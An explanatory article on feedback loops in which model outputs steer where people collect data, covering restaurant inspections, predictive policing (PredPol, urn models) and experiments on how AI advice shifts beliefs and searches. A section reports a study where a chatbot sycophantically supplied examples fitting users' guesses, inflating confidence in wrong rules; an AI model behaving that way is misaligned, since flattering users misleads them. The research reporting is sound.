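# When people guided by a model also choose what data to collect next

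## The feedback loop between model outputs and data collection

In a collection loop, a model's output influences what data people gather next, and that data then informs the model or the people. Police forces use crime forecasts to place patrols, tax offices use risk scores to pick whom to audit, and doctors use them to decide whom to test. These choices also affect what people later learn, because police make few arrests where they don't patrol and an untested patient gets no diagnosis. An error in the original output can therefore last a long time, because people acting on it have no reason to collect the wider data that would expose it.

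A model here is a procedure that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown. Developers usually fit it to training data, a set of past cases for which they have both the known facts (the features) and the recorded outcome (the label). For restaurant inspections, the features might be the age of the business and its past fines, and the label would be whether an inspector wrote up a violation. The label can differ from the actual conditions in the kitchen. Retraining means fitting the model again on data that includes what people gathered while it was in use.

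### Five steps, with or without retraining

The loop runs as follows.

1. The model gives an output, such as a score, a ranked list or a map.
2. A person who sees the output updates a belief about where the problem lies.
3. That person makes a collection decision: where to look, whom to test or what to measure.
4. Data comes back, mostly or only from the places that the person chose.
5. The model or the person learns from the data. Developers may retrain the model, or the person may simply grow more or less sure.

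The feedback loop does not require anyone to retrain the model or even run it again. An inspector who reads one list of risky restaurants in January can keep going back to them all year because of what she finds there.

*Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai et al., 2022) tested a version of the loop without a model. Players of an online game visited a fictional city with four groups of inhabitants. In each of 40 rounds they picked one person to help with a small business, and they earned a cent if that person helped. All four groups helped 90% of the time. Players who chose their own partners picked from their favourite group 22 times on average and from the others 10, 7 and 5 times. Afterwards they estimated how many times in 100 each group would help, and their average estimates were 86 for the favourite group and 67, 57 and 42 for the others. Players whom the program paired at random,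 ten times with each group, gave average estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76. Because estimates differed between groups even under random pairing, the effect of choosing is best measured by comparing the gaps between the highest and lowest estimates, which were 44 points with choice and 17 without. The contrast was weaker but still clear in a second, larger experiment, with gaps of 32 and 22 points.

That second experiment also included people who chose nothing and only saw another player's partners and results, in the same order. Their estimates spread slightly more widely than the choosers' did, so the lopsided sample was enough to mislead people even when they hadn't chosen it. Before the first experiment began, Bai et al. also told some players that one group was rich and generous. Although all groups were equally helpful, these players ended up seeing larger differences between them than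 players who had been told nothing. The hint corresponds to the model's output in step 1.

### Two districts with the same rate

Suppose a city inspects restaurants in two districts, North and South, and 10% of the restaurants in each break the rules. An old model rates North as the problem area, so the city carries out 80 of its 100 inspections in North and 20 in South. On average, inspectors will find 8 violations in North and 2 in South.

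If the city divides the next 100 inspections in proportion to the violations it found, North's share is 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%, the same as before. Any other starting split would also repeat. For example, a 60 to 40 split yields 6 violations in one district and 4 in the other, which leads to another 60 to 40 split. These findings are self-confirming data because they appear to support the belief about North, but that belief determined where the inspectors went.

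Comparing rates corrects the false impression that violations are more common in North. Inspectors found 8 violations in 80 visits to North and 2 in 20 visits to South, a rate of 10% in both. Calculating these rates only requires recording the number of visits along with the number of violations found.

People often remember counts rather than rates. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of research on judgment, describe experiments with simulated opinion polls in which people stored outcomes as frequencies, not probabilities. Turning a frequency into a probability requires keeping track of the times when nothing happened, which burdens attention and memory. An inspector, for example, remembers the eight dirty kitchens in North better than the 72 clean ones.

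Chance does not reliably correct the error either. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a single officer who visits one of two areas with the same crime rate each day, choosing at random in proportion to each area's recorded incidents. Each area's long-run share of visits settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts. If North starts with 8 recorded incidents and the other area with 2, North's long-run share averages 80% and has about a 2% chance of being less than half. An officer who chose between the areas with equal probability each day would learn that their crime rates are the same.

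Comparing rates also has a limit, because a district's rate can't be calculated without inspections there. If the city sends all 100 inspections to North, it finds about 10 violations there and none in South, and South's rate is zero divided by zero. Recording that as 0% would make South look free of violations when its rate is unknown. South can also look free of violations after a small number of inspections. With 20 inspections and a true rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that inspectors find no violations there. If the city compared rates at that point and stopped inspecting South as a result, it would never collect the data to discover its mistake. Psychologists call a closely related pattern the hot-stove effect, in which someone avoids repeating a bad experience and so never learns that it was untypical.

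### Three effects that look alike in the data

In the example so far, South had violations that nobody saw. Two other causes can produce the same lopsided record, and they need different remedies.

An *unobserved outcome* is a fact that exists but that an earlier decision kept anyone from recording. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers use the term *selective labels* when outcomes are recorded only for the cases that an earlier decision made visible, such as defendants whom a judge releases before trial.

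With a *changed outcome*, the prediction, or the action people take on it, alters the fact itself. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose that frequent visits frighten restaurant owners in North into cleaning up, and the true violation rate there falls to 5%. Inspectors then find 4 violations in 80 visits, which is the correct rate for North under heavy inspection but a poor estimate of what the rate would be if the inspectors left. Performative prediction is the general name for prediction that changes the distribution of the outcomes or data it is about.

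A *changed record* occurs when the standard for recording facts changes but the facts do not. Inspectors who expect trouble in North may write up a cracked tile that they would let pass in South. If this raises North's recorded rate to 15%, they report 12 violations in 80 visits there, compared with 2 in 20 visits (10%) in South. Comparing rates does not correct this error and makes it look somewhat more credible.

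The city can tell the three apart fairly well by sending inspectors who do not know the model's score to a random set of restaurants in both districts, with one written standard. If outcomes had only gone unobserved, or if the recording had shifted, the two districts will now look the same. If the outcome itself has changed, the difference will persist, and the city would need a comparison group that had never received its extra attention.

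### The classification by Pagan and colleagues

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the most systematic account of where a decision can re-enter a system of this kind. It describes a chain that starts when a person from the population enters the system. The person's real characteristics give rise to measurable features and, later, to an outcome. A model fitted on past cases predicts the outcome from the features, and a decision follows. The decision can then feed back into every link except the act of prediction itself, which gives five loops.

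| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that understands them badly | Representation: the data stop resembling the population |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical: the data are accurate, but past decisions made the world unequal |
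| Feature | The measurable facts that the model takes in | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement: the record drifts from the thing it stands for |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A lender sees repayment only from people who got a loan | Representation |
| Outcome | The outcome, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

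Several loops can run at once, and lending alone can involve all five. Pagan and colleagues also distinguish adversarial versions, in which the people affected respond strategically. A student may cram for an admissions test without becoming better prepared for college, and violations may rise in places inspectors never visit. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the later published version of the classification, which Pagan and colleagues checked against 27 papers. That version adds a medical example of the outcome loop, in which a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so the patient receives palliative care and dies without the treatment that would have worked.

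Unobserved outcomes belong mainly to the ML model loop, in which the decision determines which cases enter the data set. According to Pagan and colleagues, there is no such loop if the same data would arrive whatever the decision was, however often the developers retrain the model. Changed outcomes belong to the outcome loop, or to the individual loop if the person has changed permanently. The scheme has no separate loop for changed records. It treats the step from a person's characteristics to the label as a single link, so a stricter inspector and a dirtier kitchen enter at the same point. It also describes loops that pass back through the system's own parts, which excludes the players in the fictional city, who had no system. Collection loops are broader than the ML model loop because they include such cases.

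### Good scores on the wrong data

Developers normally judge a model by comparing its predictions with labels. When the model has influenced which labels exist, the comparison can flatter it.

Suppose a city has 1,000 restaurants and a model flags 100 of them. Inspectors visit only those and find violations at 30. That is three times the usual rate, so the model is useful. Because nobody inspected the other 900, the city's records show no violations there, and the model appears to have missed none. If 10% of those restaurants break the rules, there are 90 more violations, and the model has helped inspectors find only 30 of 120, or a quarter. Collecting more data from flagged restaurants won't reveal the other 90. Pagan and colleagues class this as evaluation bias, which arises when past decisions have shaped the sample that developers use for testing.

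A model can also appear more accurate than it is when its predictions change the outcomes used to test it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to users whose predicted interest is above one half and retrains after every round. In one run, a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and not receiving one lowered it by the same amount. The model started out unbiased. After about 10,000 steps, it was predicting clicks that its own recommendations had partly determined. Its estimates of users' actual interests were off by roughly 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, too high for one group and too low for the other. A test against recorded clicks would not have detected this error.

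In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) warn that such inflated scores give a model's users false confidence. They add that the distortion can make a good model look bad. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and the care works, those patients aren't readmitted and the predictions appear to have failed. A model retrained on that record would then underestimate the risk of patients who get no extra care.

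People can also overrate their own judgment when their decisions determine which outcomes they see. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of an employer, who has no obvious way to assess the job applicants it turned down. If most applicants are capable, or if new recruits get good training because someone had faith in them, the people hired will do well even if the selection was poor. Using a formal model of such tasks, Einhorn and Hogarth found that people can become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

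### Harmful loops and efficient targeting

A feedback loop can correct a model's errors or reinforce them, depending on whether new data can still contradict the model. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and the feature loop removed the error over time because new clicks kept correcting the record.

A feedback loop becomes harmful when an early belief is wrong, data collection follows that belief closely, and little data comes from other sources. When Pagan and colleagues ran the ML model loop, their model quickly became accurate for the group that received many recommendations but stayed poor for the other group much longer. It recovered only because random noise pushed a few members of the neglected group over the threshold, which let the platform see how they responded. An independent source of data also helps,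 but it may not be enough. Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop in their policing model but don't remove it if incidents that officers discover on patrol still count as before.

The error is also hard to notice because it doesn't worsen the collector's results. With a 10% violation rate in both districts, the city finds about 10 violations per 100 inspections whether it splits them 80 to 20 or evenly, so poor results never prompt a review. The error does harm restaurant owners in North, who face four times as many inspections as owners in South, and it misleads anyone who later uses the counts to judge where the dirty kitchens are. Similarly, the players in the fictional city had no reason to try other groups, because their favourite group really did help nine times out of ten.

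When the difference is real, following it is efficient. If 20% of restaurants in North break the rules and 5% in South, 100 inspections split 80 to 20 find 17 violations, while an even split finds 12.5. Bai et al. saw the same in their game. When the groups' true rates of helping were 10%, 30%, 50% and 90%, players who chose freely found the best group and judged the groups more accurately than when all four were alike, although their impressions of the group they met least were still off. That error may be acceptable to someone who only wants a good partner, but not when the same data must also be used to estimate something else, such as how common violations are in South or whether they are rising. Such estimates require some exploration, which means collecting data where the model predicts few violations to learn whether it is right. With rates of 20% and 5%, every ten inspections that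 the city moves from North to South find 1.5 fewer violations on average.

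## Experiments on how AI advice changes what people look for

People seldom explore in this sense unless something prompts them to. When they test an idea, they mostly check cases where they expect it to hold. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, studied this habit with a number puzzle. He told 29 people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples, each of which got a yes or a no. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Most people guessed something narrower, such as "increasing by 2", and tried triples like 8-10-12, which always got a yes. Only 6 of the 29 named the right rule at their first attempt, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study that gives the same puzzle to language models. Of Wason's 29 participants, 21 eventually found the rule.

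### Positive tests and when they work

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. A positive test checks a case for which the hypothesis predicts a yes, and a negative test checks one for which it predicts a no. If the hypothesis is "increasing by 2", 8-10-12 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative one. Whether either test can refute the hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis overlaps with the true rule. The table uses "increasing by 2" as the hypothesis.

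| True rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | No, because every triple that increases by 2 also fits the true rule | Yes: 2-4-7 gets an unexpected yes |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets an unexpected no | Yes: 4-6-2 gets an unexpected yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets an unexpected no | No, because every triple that fits the true rule also increases by 2 |
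| Increasing by 2 | No, the hypothesis is right | No, the hypothesis is right |

Wason deliberately chose a rule broader than the obvious guesses, so a person who ran only positive tests could go on forever without meeting a no. Outside the laboratory people usually don't know which row of the table they are in. Klayman and Ha therefore worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a hypothesis when its relation to the truth is unknown. Let p(t) be the share of all cases that really have the property and p(h) the share that the hypothesis picks out. If z⁺ is the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and z⁻ the chance that a negative test does, then

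z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h).

When the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, setting p(h) equal to p(t) simplifies the formula to z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p(t))/p(t). Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to show that the hypothesis is wrong whenever fewer than half of all cases have the property.

Suppose 100 of a city's 1,000 restaurants break the rules, and an inspector has a theory that picks out 100 restaurants, 30 of them correctly. A visit to one of those 100 has a 70% chance of contradicting the theory, because 70 of them follow the rules. The other 900 restaurants include the remaining 70 offenders, so a visit to one of them has only about an 8% chance of contradicting it. When problems are rare, looking where one expects them is a sensible way to find out that a theory is wrong.

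It reveals only false alarms, though, not the 70 offenders her theory missed. Klayman and Ha point out that this may suit a personnel director, who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about passing over a good one. It doesn't suit a doctor dealing with a serious contagious disease. They also describe a more efficient way to find misses than searching the 900 at random, which is to start from known cases and check whether the theory would have picked them out. If diners are equally likely to report an offender whether or not the theory flags it, 70% of the offenders they report will be ones the inspector missed.

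### When a chatbot chooses the examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), a chatbot supplied new triples instead of letting the players choose them. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with what a user already believes. The 557 online participants played with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and this time the rule was "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, a participant saw a triple, wrote down a guess at the rule and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two. The chatbot's instructions varied between groups.

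| How the chatbot chose the next triple | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even-number triples, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about the triples, and 11.8% found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had almost the same effect as one told to confirm participants' guesses. The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery, because the difference in discovery between people whose triples fitted their guess (8.4%) and people whose triples contradicted it (14.1%) could be due to chance. The difference between random triples and the ordinary chatbot was too large to put down to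 chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison. People who got random triples were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16%, against 2% of those whose triples fitted their guess), which makes the size of the drop in confidence less certain.

Triples that contradicted the guess helped only about half as many people as random triples did. One possible reason is that a counterexample to one guess can still fit a similar one. For example, if someone guesses "increases by 2", the chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which fits "goes up in equal steps".

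Batista and Griffiths explain the rise in confidence without assuming the user is biased. Under Bayes' rule, a reasoner multiplies the belief in each hypothesis, p(h), by the probability of the new data if that hypothesis were true, p(d | h), then rescales the beliefs so they add up to one. If the examples come from the real process, the reasoner's belief concentrates over time on the hypothesis that best matches that process. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from the user's hypothesis, h\*. These examples tend to be more probable under h\* than under its rivals, so belief in h\* grows whether or not it is true.

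Averaged over all users, however, belief in each hypothesis does not change. Suppose that 60% of users guess "increasing by 2" after seeing 2-4-6 and 40% guess "even numbers". After a long conversation, nearly everyone is certain, but the split is still 60 to 40. The users' only mistake is treating the examples as a fair sample of the world, much as people in the fictional-city experiment did when they watched another player's lopsided choices.

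### Search queries and prior beliefs

That experiment measured what people believed but not how they chose data, because the chatbot chose every triple. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) measured both, in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In many of these studies, people chose what information to collect by writing their own search queries.

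In one study, 768 people gave their opinions on topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and bitcoin, then wrote a Google query to learn more. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each query. Most queries were neutral, with 9% to 34% leaning one way depending on the topic, and query direction correlated weakly with the writer's opinion (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other people who each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written the query to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was unintended.

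Leung and Urminsky then tested the effect of slanted queries by assigning them at random. Some people googled "nuclear energy is good", for instance, and others "nuclear energy is bad". Across 1,658 participants and six topics, opinions afterwards differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations in the direction of the query. Answers from ChatGPT-3.5 moved opinions by about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. When 251 people saw identical results under different queries, their opinions did not differ, so the wording of the query was not responsible for the effect.

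Another study had 751 people search for caffeine's health effects, some in their own words and the rest with the query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, a person who started one point more favourable to caffeine than someone else ended 0.64 points more favourable on average. Among those who used the balanced query, the figure was 0.55. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant but modest, and most of the initial difference in opinion remained even after a balanced search.

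### Learning a model's bias

A model can also change how people judge evidence in front of them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people first looked briefly at 100 sets of 12 faces each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. When the researchers trained an image-recognition model with those answers as labels, it classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

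The model exaggerated the slant because the labels were noisy. If nothing in a picture helped predict the label, and 53% of labels were "more sad", a model would do best by answering "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with random labels that had the same 3-point slant, and the model called every set sad. With accurate labels and the same slant, its bias stayed at 3 points.

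Another 50 people then did the task alongside the biased model. On each trial they gave their own answer before seeing the model's, so they couldn't copy it. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time beforehand, 50.7% in the first block of trials with the model, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such rise. The rise was smaller when the researchers described the same model as another person, with the rate reaching 55.3% in the last block.

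Accurate advice improved people's own estimates. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After 30 trials with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large relative to the usual spread in each measure. Users who try to correct for a biased model may therefore correct too little.

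These experiments measured only judgment, because participants' beliefs did not affect which pictures they saw. In the main experiments, Glickman and Sharot also did not retrain the model on the later, more biased answers, so they showed only one pass through the loop. The experiments do not show whether the acquired bias lasts.

### Experts under time pressure

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathology experts, whose practice in judging images might help them resist this kind of influence. Most had at least 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with a real model's estimate on screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

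The study distinguishes two ways advice can mislead. In *automation bias*, people rely on a machine's output instead of looking for information themselves, so they follow its errors or overlook what it missed. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and accept whatever fits an existing belief. Here it would lead an expert to accept a wrong estimate more readily because it resembled her own.

The experts did weigh advice in this way. When the model's estimate was within 15 points of an expert's own earlier one, and both were wrong in the same direction, the model's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the expert's own had 0.25. When the two were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts' average confidence was 3.9 out of 5 when the estimates were close and 3.2 when they were not. Discounting a distant estimate can be reasonable, because an expert has some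 grounds to suspect it. But agreement is misleading when the model and the expert make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues analysed only cases in which the final answer was wrong by more than five points, so their figures don't show how often agreement led experts to the right answer.

Experts relied more on the model under time pressure, moving 55% of the way from their own estimate to the model's with a countdown and 49% without one. The link between how close the advice was to their own estimate and how closely they followed it weakened from 0.65 to 0.56 under the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, but they did not test whether the difference could be chance. Hurried experts may have accepted advice less selectively, including advice they would otherwise have doubted.

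All 28 experts assessed the same images, so this study too measures only what people believe, not what they look for. Rosbach and colleagues mention two earlier studies, both without AI, in which professionals collected their own evidence. In one, 13% of psychiatrists searched mainly for evidence that fitted their first diagnosis, and those who did were more likely to be wrong. In the other, time pressure did not significantly increase software testers' use of tests meant to confirm that a program works. Laboratory results from the general public may therefore overstate how much trained people narrow their search.

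### From a changed belief to the next search

Experiments have shown that model output shifts people's beliefs and that beliefs shift their queries, but most studies hold one of the two fixed, so there is less evidence on how the steps work together. One of Leung and Urminsky's studies comes close to a full cycle. They asked 130 people to write a query about caffeine and read the Google results, then had half of them search again. If people had noticed that their first results were one-sided, a second search should have weakened the correlation between their initial and final opinions. The correlation was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, so there was no sign of weakening, though the sample was small. Google's results are also a less direct form of advice than a score or a recommendation.

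Advice may also stop people from searching at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know something, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. In one experiment, 310 Americans answered six questions and could decline any of them, and some could also consult a model. People who don't recognise a gap in their knowledge have little reason to collect data to fill it, but the experiment recorded answers, not searches.

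A changed belief does not always lead to a changed action. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another person, and neither conversation changed what people did with the money. Slanted search results did affect a choice in Leung and Urminsky's work with 346 Dutch students. Of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits, 52% took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks. The results may differ because the drink choice depended on a fact the students were unsure of, while a donation depends more on what a person values.

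People also ignore much of the advice they get. In the faces experiment, participants kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time when the model gave a different one, but their judgments still drifted towards the model's over 300 trials.

The problem remains when a language model chooses the tests. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played 1,200 rule-discovery games similar to the 2-4-6 task, and they were less likely to find the rule in games with a larger share of positive tests.

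### Interface changes

One of the oldest successful changes did not require people to change their habits. Klayman and Ha describe a version of the 2-4-6 task in which the experimenter sorted every triple into one of two named classes, DAX and MED, instead of answering yes or no. DAX triples were those in increasing order, and all others were MED. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle far more often. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests of each, so every positive test of one rule was also a negative test of the other. Intelligence analysts use a related technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, in which they set rival explanations side by side.

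Leung and Urminsky compared changes that depend on the user with changes to the software. In a study of 431 people, they asked half to imagine, before searching, how the opposite query might have affected their beliefs. They asked the other half the same question after they had searched and given their opinions. Among those asked afterwards, people who searched for caffeine's benefits ended up 1.7 points more favourable on a seven-point scale than people who searched for its risks. The gap was 0.9 points among those asked before searching, but this approach required a prompt before every search.

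Two studies broadened the results people saw without requiring anything from them. In one, with 193 people, a custom search engine alternated results for the user's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits", and average opinion of caffeine rose from 4.2 to 4.7. In the other, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot had instructions to give the most relevant answer, and the other had instructions to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced version held more positive views afterwards (4.0 against 3.4). In both studies, people rated the broader answers as no less useful or relevant.

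Neither study scored opinions against a known truth, so these figures show that people's opinions changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results can confuse someone who wants a single fact, such as a museum's opening hours, and can expose people to misinformation that their own query would have avoided.

Broader results also help only when the missing evidence already exists. A search engine can show both sides of the caffeine question because researchers have studied both. But a tool that displays inspection records more evenly can't add findings from restaurants that nobody has inspected.

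## Predictive policing: patrols sent by crime counts

Police records have similar gaps. Police record a *reported incident* because a resident called them, and a *discovered incident* because an officer came across it on patrol. Most burglaries are reported, while officers discover much of the drug possession they record. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime is most likely on the next shift.

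The best-known product was PredPol, from a California company of the same name. It divided a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and gave each box an expected crime rate, using only the type, place and time of past incidents. The published formula for a box is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μ is the box's usual rate and the tᵢ are the times of its past incidents. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and fades at a speed set by ω. The idea comes from research on earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. The formula has no term for how many officers were in the box, so an extra incident raises the forecast by the same amount whether crime rose or more officers were there to see it.

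### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran this algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. To judge its forecasts, they estimated drug use without police data, using a national health survey and a synthetic population, a simulated list of residents that matches the city's real make-up. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two mostly poor and non-white areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

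Lum and Isaac then computed the algorithm's forecast for every day of 2011. If police had followed it, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. The algorithm reproduced an imbalance already in the records, and no collection loop was involved because the simulated patrols added nothing to them.

In a further simulation, Lum and Isaac raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The forecast rate in targeted places, relative to other places, rose above its level in the run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption about how much more crime officers would find, not a measurement.

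According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study hypothetical, because police don't typically use the algorithm for drug crimes and Oakland did not use the software. Others objected that people don't always take drugs where they live. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum added that the feedback result would hold even if the map of drug use were wrong, since it only requires officers to find additional crime where the algorithm sends them. That is true, but the result then depends heavily on the assumed 20%.

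### Patrols as draws from an urn

The two-area policing model of Ensign and colleagues is simple enough to solve exactly. It works like an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured to show whether the incident was in area A or area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers an incident, another ball of the same colour is added. The model assumes that the officer's discoveries reflect the area's true crime rate, that this rate never changes, and that nobody else adds to the record.

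Suppose the rates are equal. Days without an incident leave the urn unchanged, so only the sequence of discoveries matters. With n_A and n_B balls at the start, the next discovery falls in A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B). The probability of finding one incident in A and then one in B is

n_A / (n_A + n_B) × n_B / (n_A + n_B + 1).

Reversing the order swaps the two numerators and leaves the product the same. The probability of a longer sequence also depends on how many incidents fall in each area, not on their order. By a theorem of de Finetti, such a process behaves as if someone had drawn a single number at the start and used it as the chance that each later discovery is in A. For this urn, that number comes from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whose average is n_A / (n_A + n_B).

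With one ball of each colour, every long-run share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Larger starting counts narrow the range around the historical share, so a long police record makes the error in the long-run share more predictable without making it smaller. If A starts with 609 recorded incidents and B with 379, A's long-run share averages 61.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, even though the true rates are equal and an even split would be right.

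When the rates differ, all patrols eventually go to the area with the higher rate, whatever the starting counts. Suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B gains slightly more balls per visit, and these bring more visits, so its advantage compounds. Ensign and colleagues treat patrols in proportion to crime as correct, which would give B 52.4% of patrols. A force that wanted only to find as many incidents as possible might prefer to send everyone to B, but it would find only 11 incidents per 100 visits instead of 10.5, and it would never notice if crime in A later rose.

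Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with figures for two areas of Oakland, using the starting counts of 609 and 379 given above and daily crime rates of 3.69 and 2.82. The busier area should have received 3.69 / (3.69 + 2.82), or 56.7%, of patrols, but in the simulation its share went to 100%.

These results hold in the long run, and a system reaches them faster if it discards old records sooner. In an urn that keeps every record, with rates of 10% and 11% and equal starting counts, A's count typically has to grow about a thousandfold before B gets twice as many visits as A. If a police force instead splits each year's patrols in proportion to the previous year's discoveries, B gets twice as many patrols after about seven years, because the ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a tenth each year. PredPol's algorithm uses a sliding window of recent incidents, so it is closer to the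 faster case.

### Adding crimes that residents report

Reported incidents reach the record wherever the officer happens to be. They pull the shares towards the true pattern, while discovered incidents keep pulling towards the area with more visits. Write r_A and r_B for the reports per day in each area, and d_A and d_B for the incidents an officer would discover on a day there. The urn settles when A's share of patrols, s, equals its share of new records:

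s = (r_A + s × d_A) / (r_A + r_B + s × d_A + (1 − s) × d_B).

The table shows the solution for the two Oakland rates, assuming that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs and that both kinds of incident count equally.

| What enters the record | Long-run share of patrols in the busier area |
|---|---|
| Discovered incidents only | 100% |
| Both, with reports arriving at a tenth of the discovery rate | 78.9% |
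| Both, with reports arriving at the discovery rate | 59.9% |
| Reported incidents only | 56.7% (correct) |

Some error remains in the mixed cases because a discovered incident enters the data only if the officer was there. The area with more crime gets extra records both because it has more crime and because officers visit it more often. If both areas had the same crime rate and the same rate of reporting, even a few reports would eventually bring the split back to 50%.

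### Discarding some of the discoveries

Ensign and colleagues' repair changes what goes into the forecasting system and leaves the system itself alone. For two areas it works like this:

1. The system picks A with probability p_A or B with probability p_B, and the two add up to one.
2. The officer goes there and may discover an incident.
3. If the incident was in A, the system records it with probability p_B and otherwise discards it. If it was in B, the system records it with probability p_A.

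The chance of a new record in A on a given day is p_A × λ_A × p_B, where λ_A is the true rate. In B it is p_B × λ_B × p_A. Both contain p_A × p_B, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B however the patrols were split. Over time the urn's contents come to match the true rates.

This is a form of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of having been collected. Plain weighting would count an incident in A as 1/p_A incidents. The repair instead records it with probability p_B, which is 1/p_A multiplied by p_A × p_B, a factor common to both areas.

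The restaurant inspectors found 8 violations in North and 2 in South after splitting 100 visits 80 to 20. Weighting divides each count by its share of the visits, which gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 and 2 / 0.2 = 10. Discarding keeps a fifth of North's violations and four-fifths of South's, which leaves 1.6 in each on average. Both methods recover the equal rates, but discarding throws away about two-thirds of the findings. Weighting keeps them all, though a few observations from South can then move the estimate a lot.

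This problem becomes severe when one area has almost no chance of a visit. If p_B is one in a thousand, the officer goes to B about once in three years, and a single discovery there counts as a thousand. The estimate for B stays at zero for years and then jumps. Discarding avoids the jump, but the system then records only one in a thousand of the incidents in A and almost never visits B. The record therefore hardly changes, and a wrong starting split can last for decades. Neither method works if p_B is zero, because the officer never visits B.

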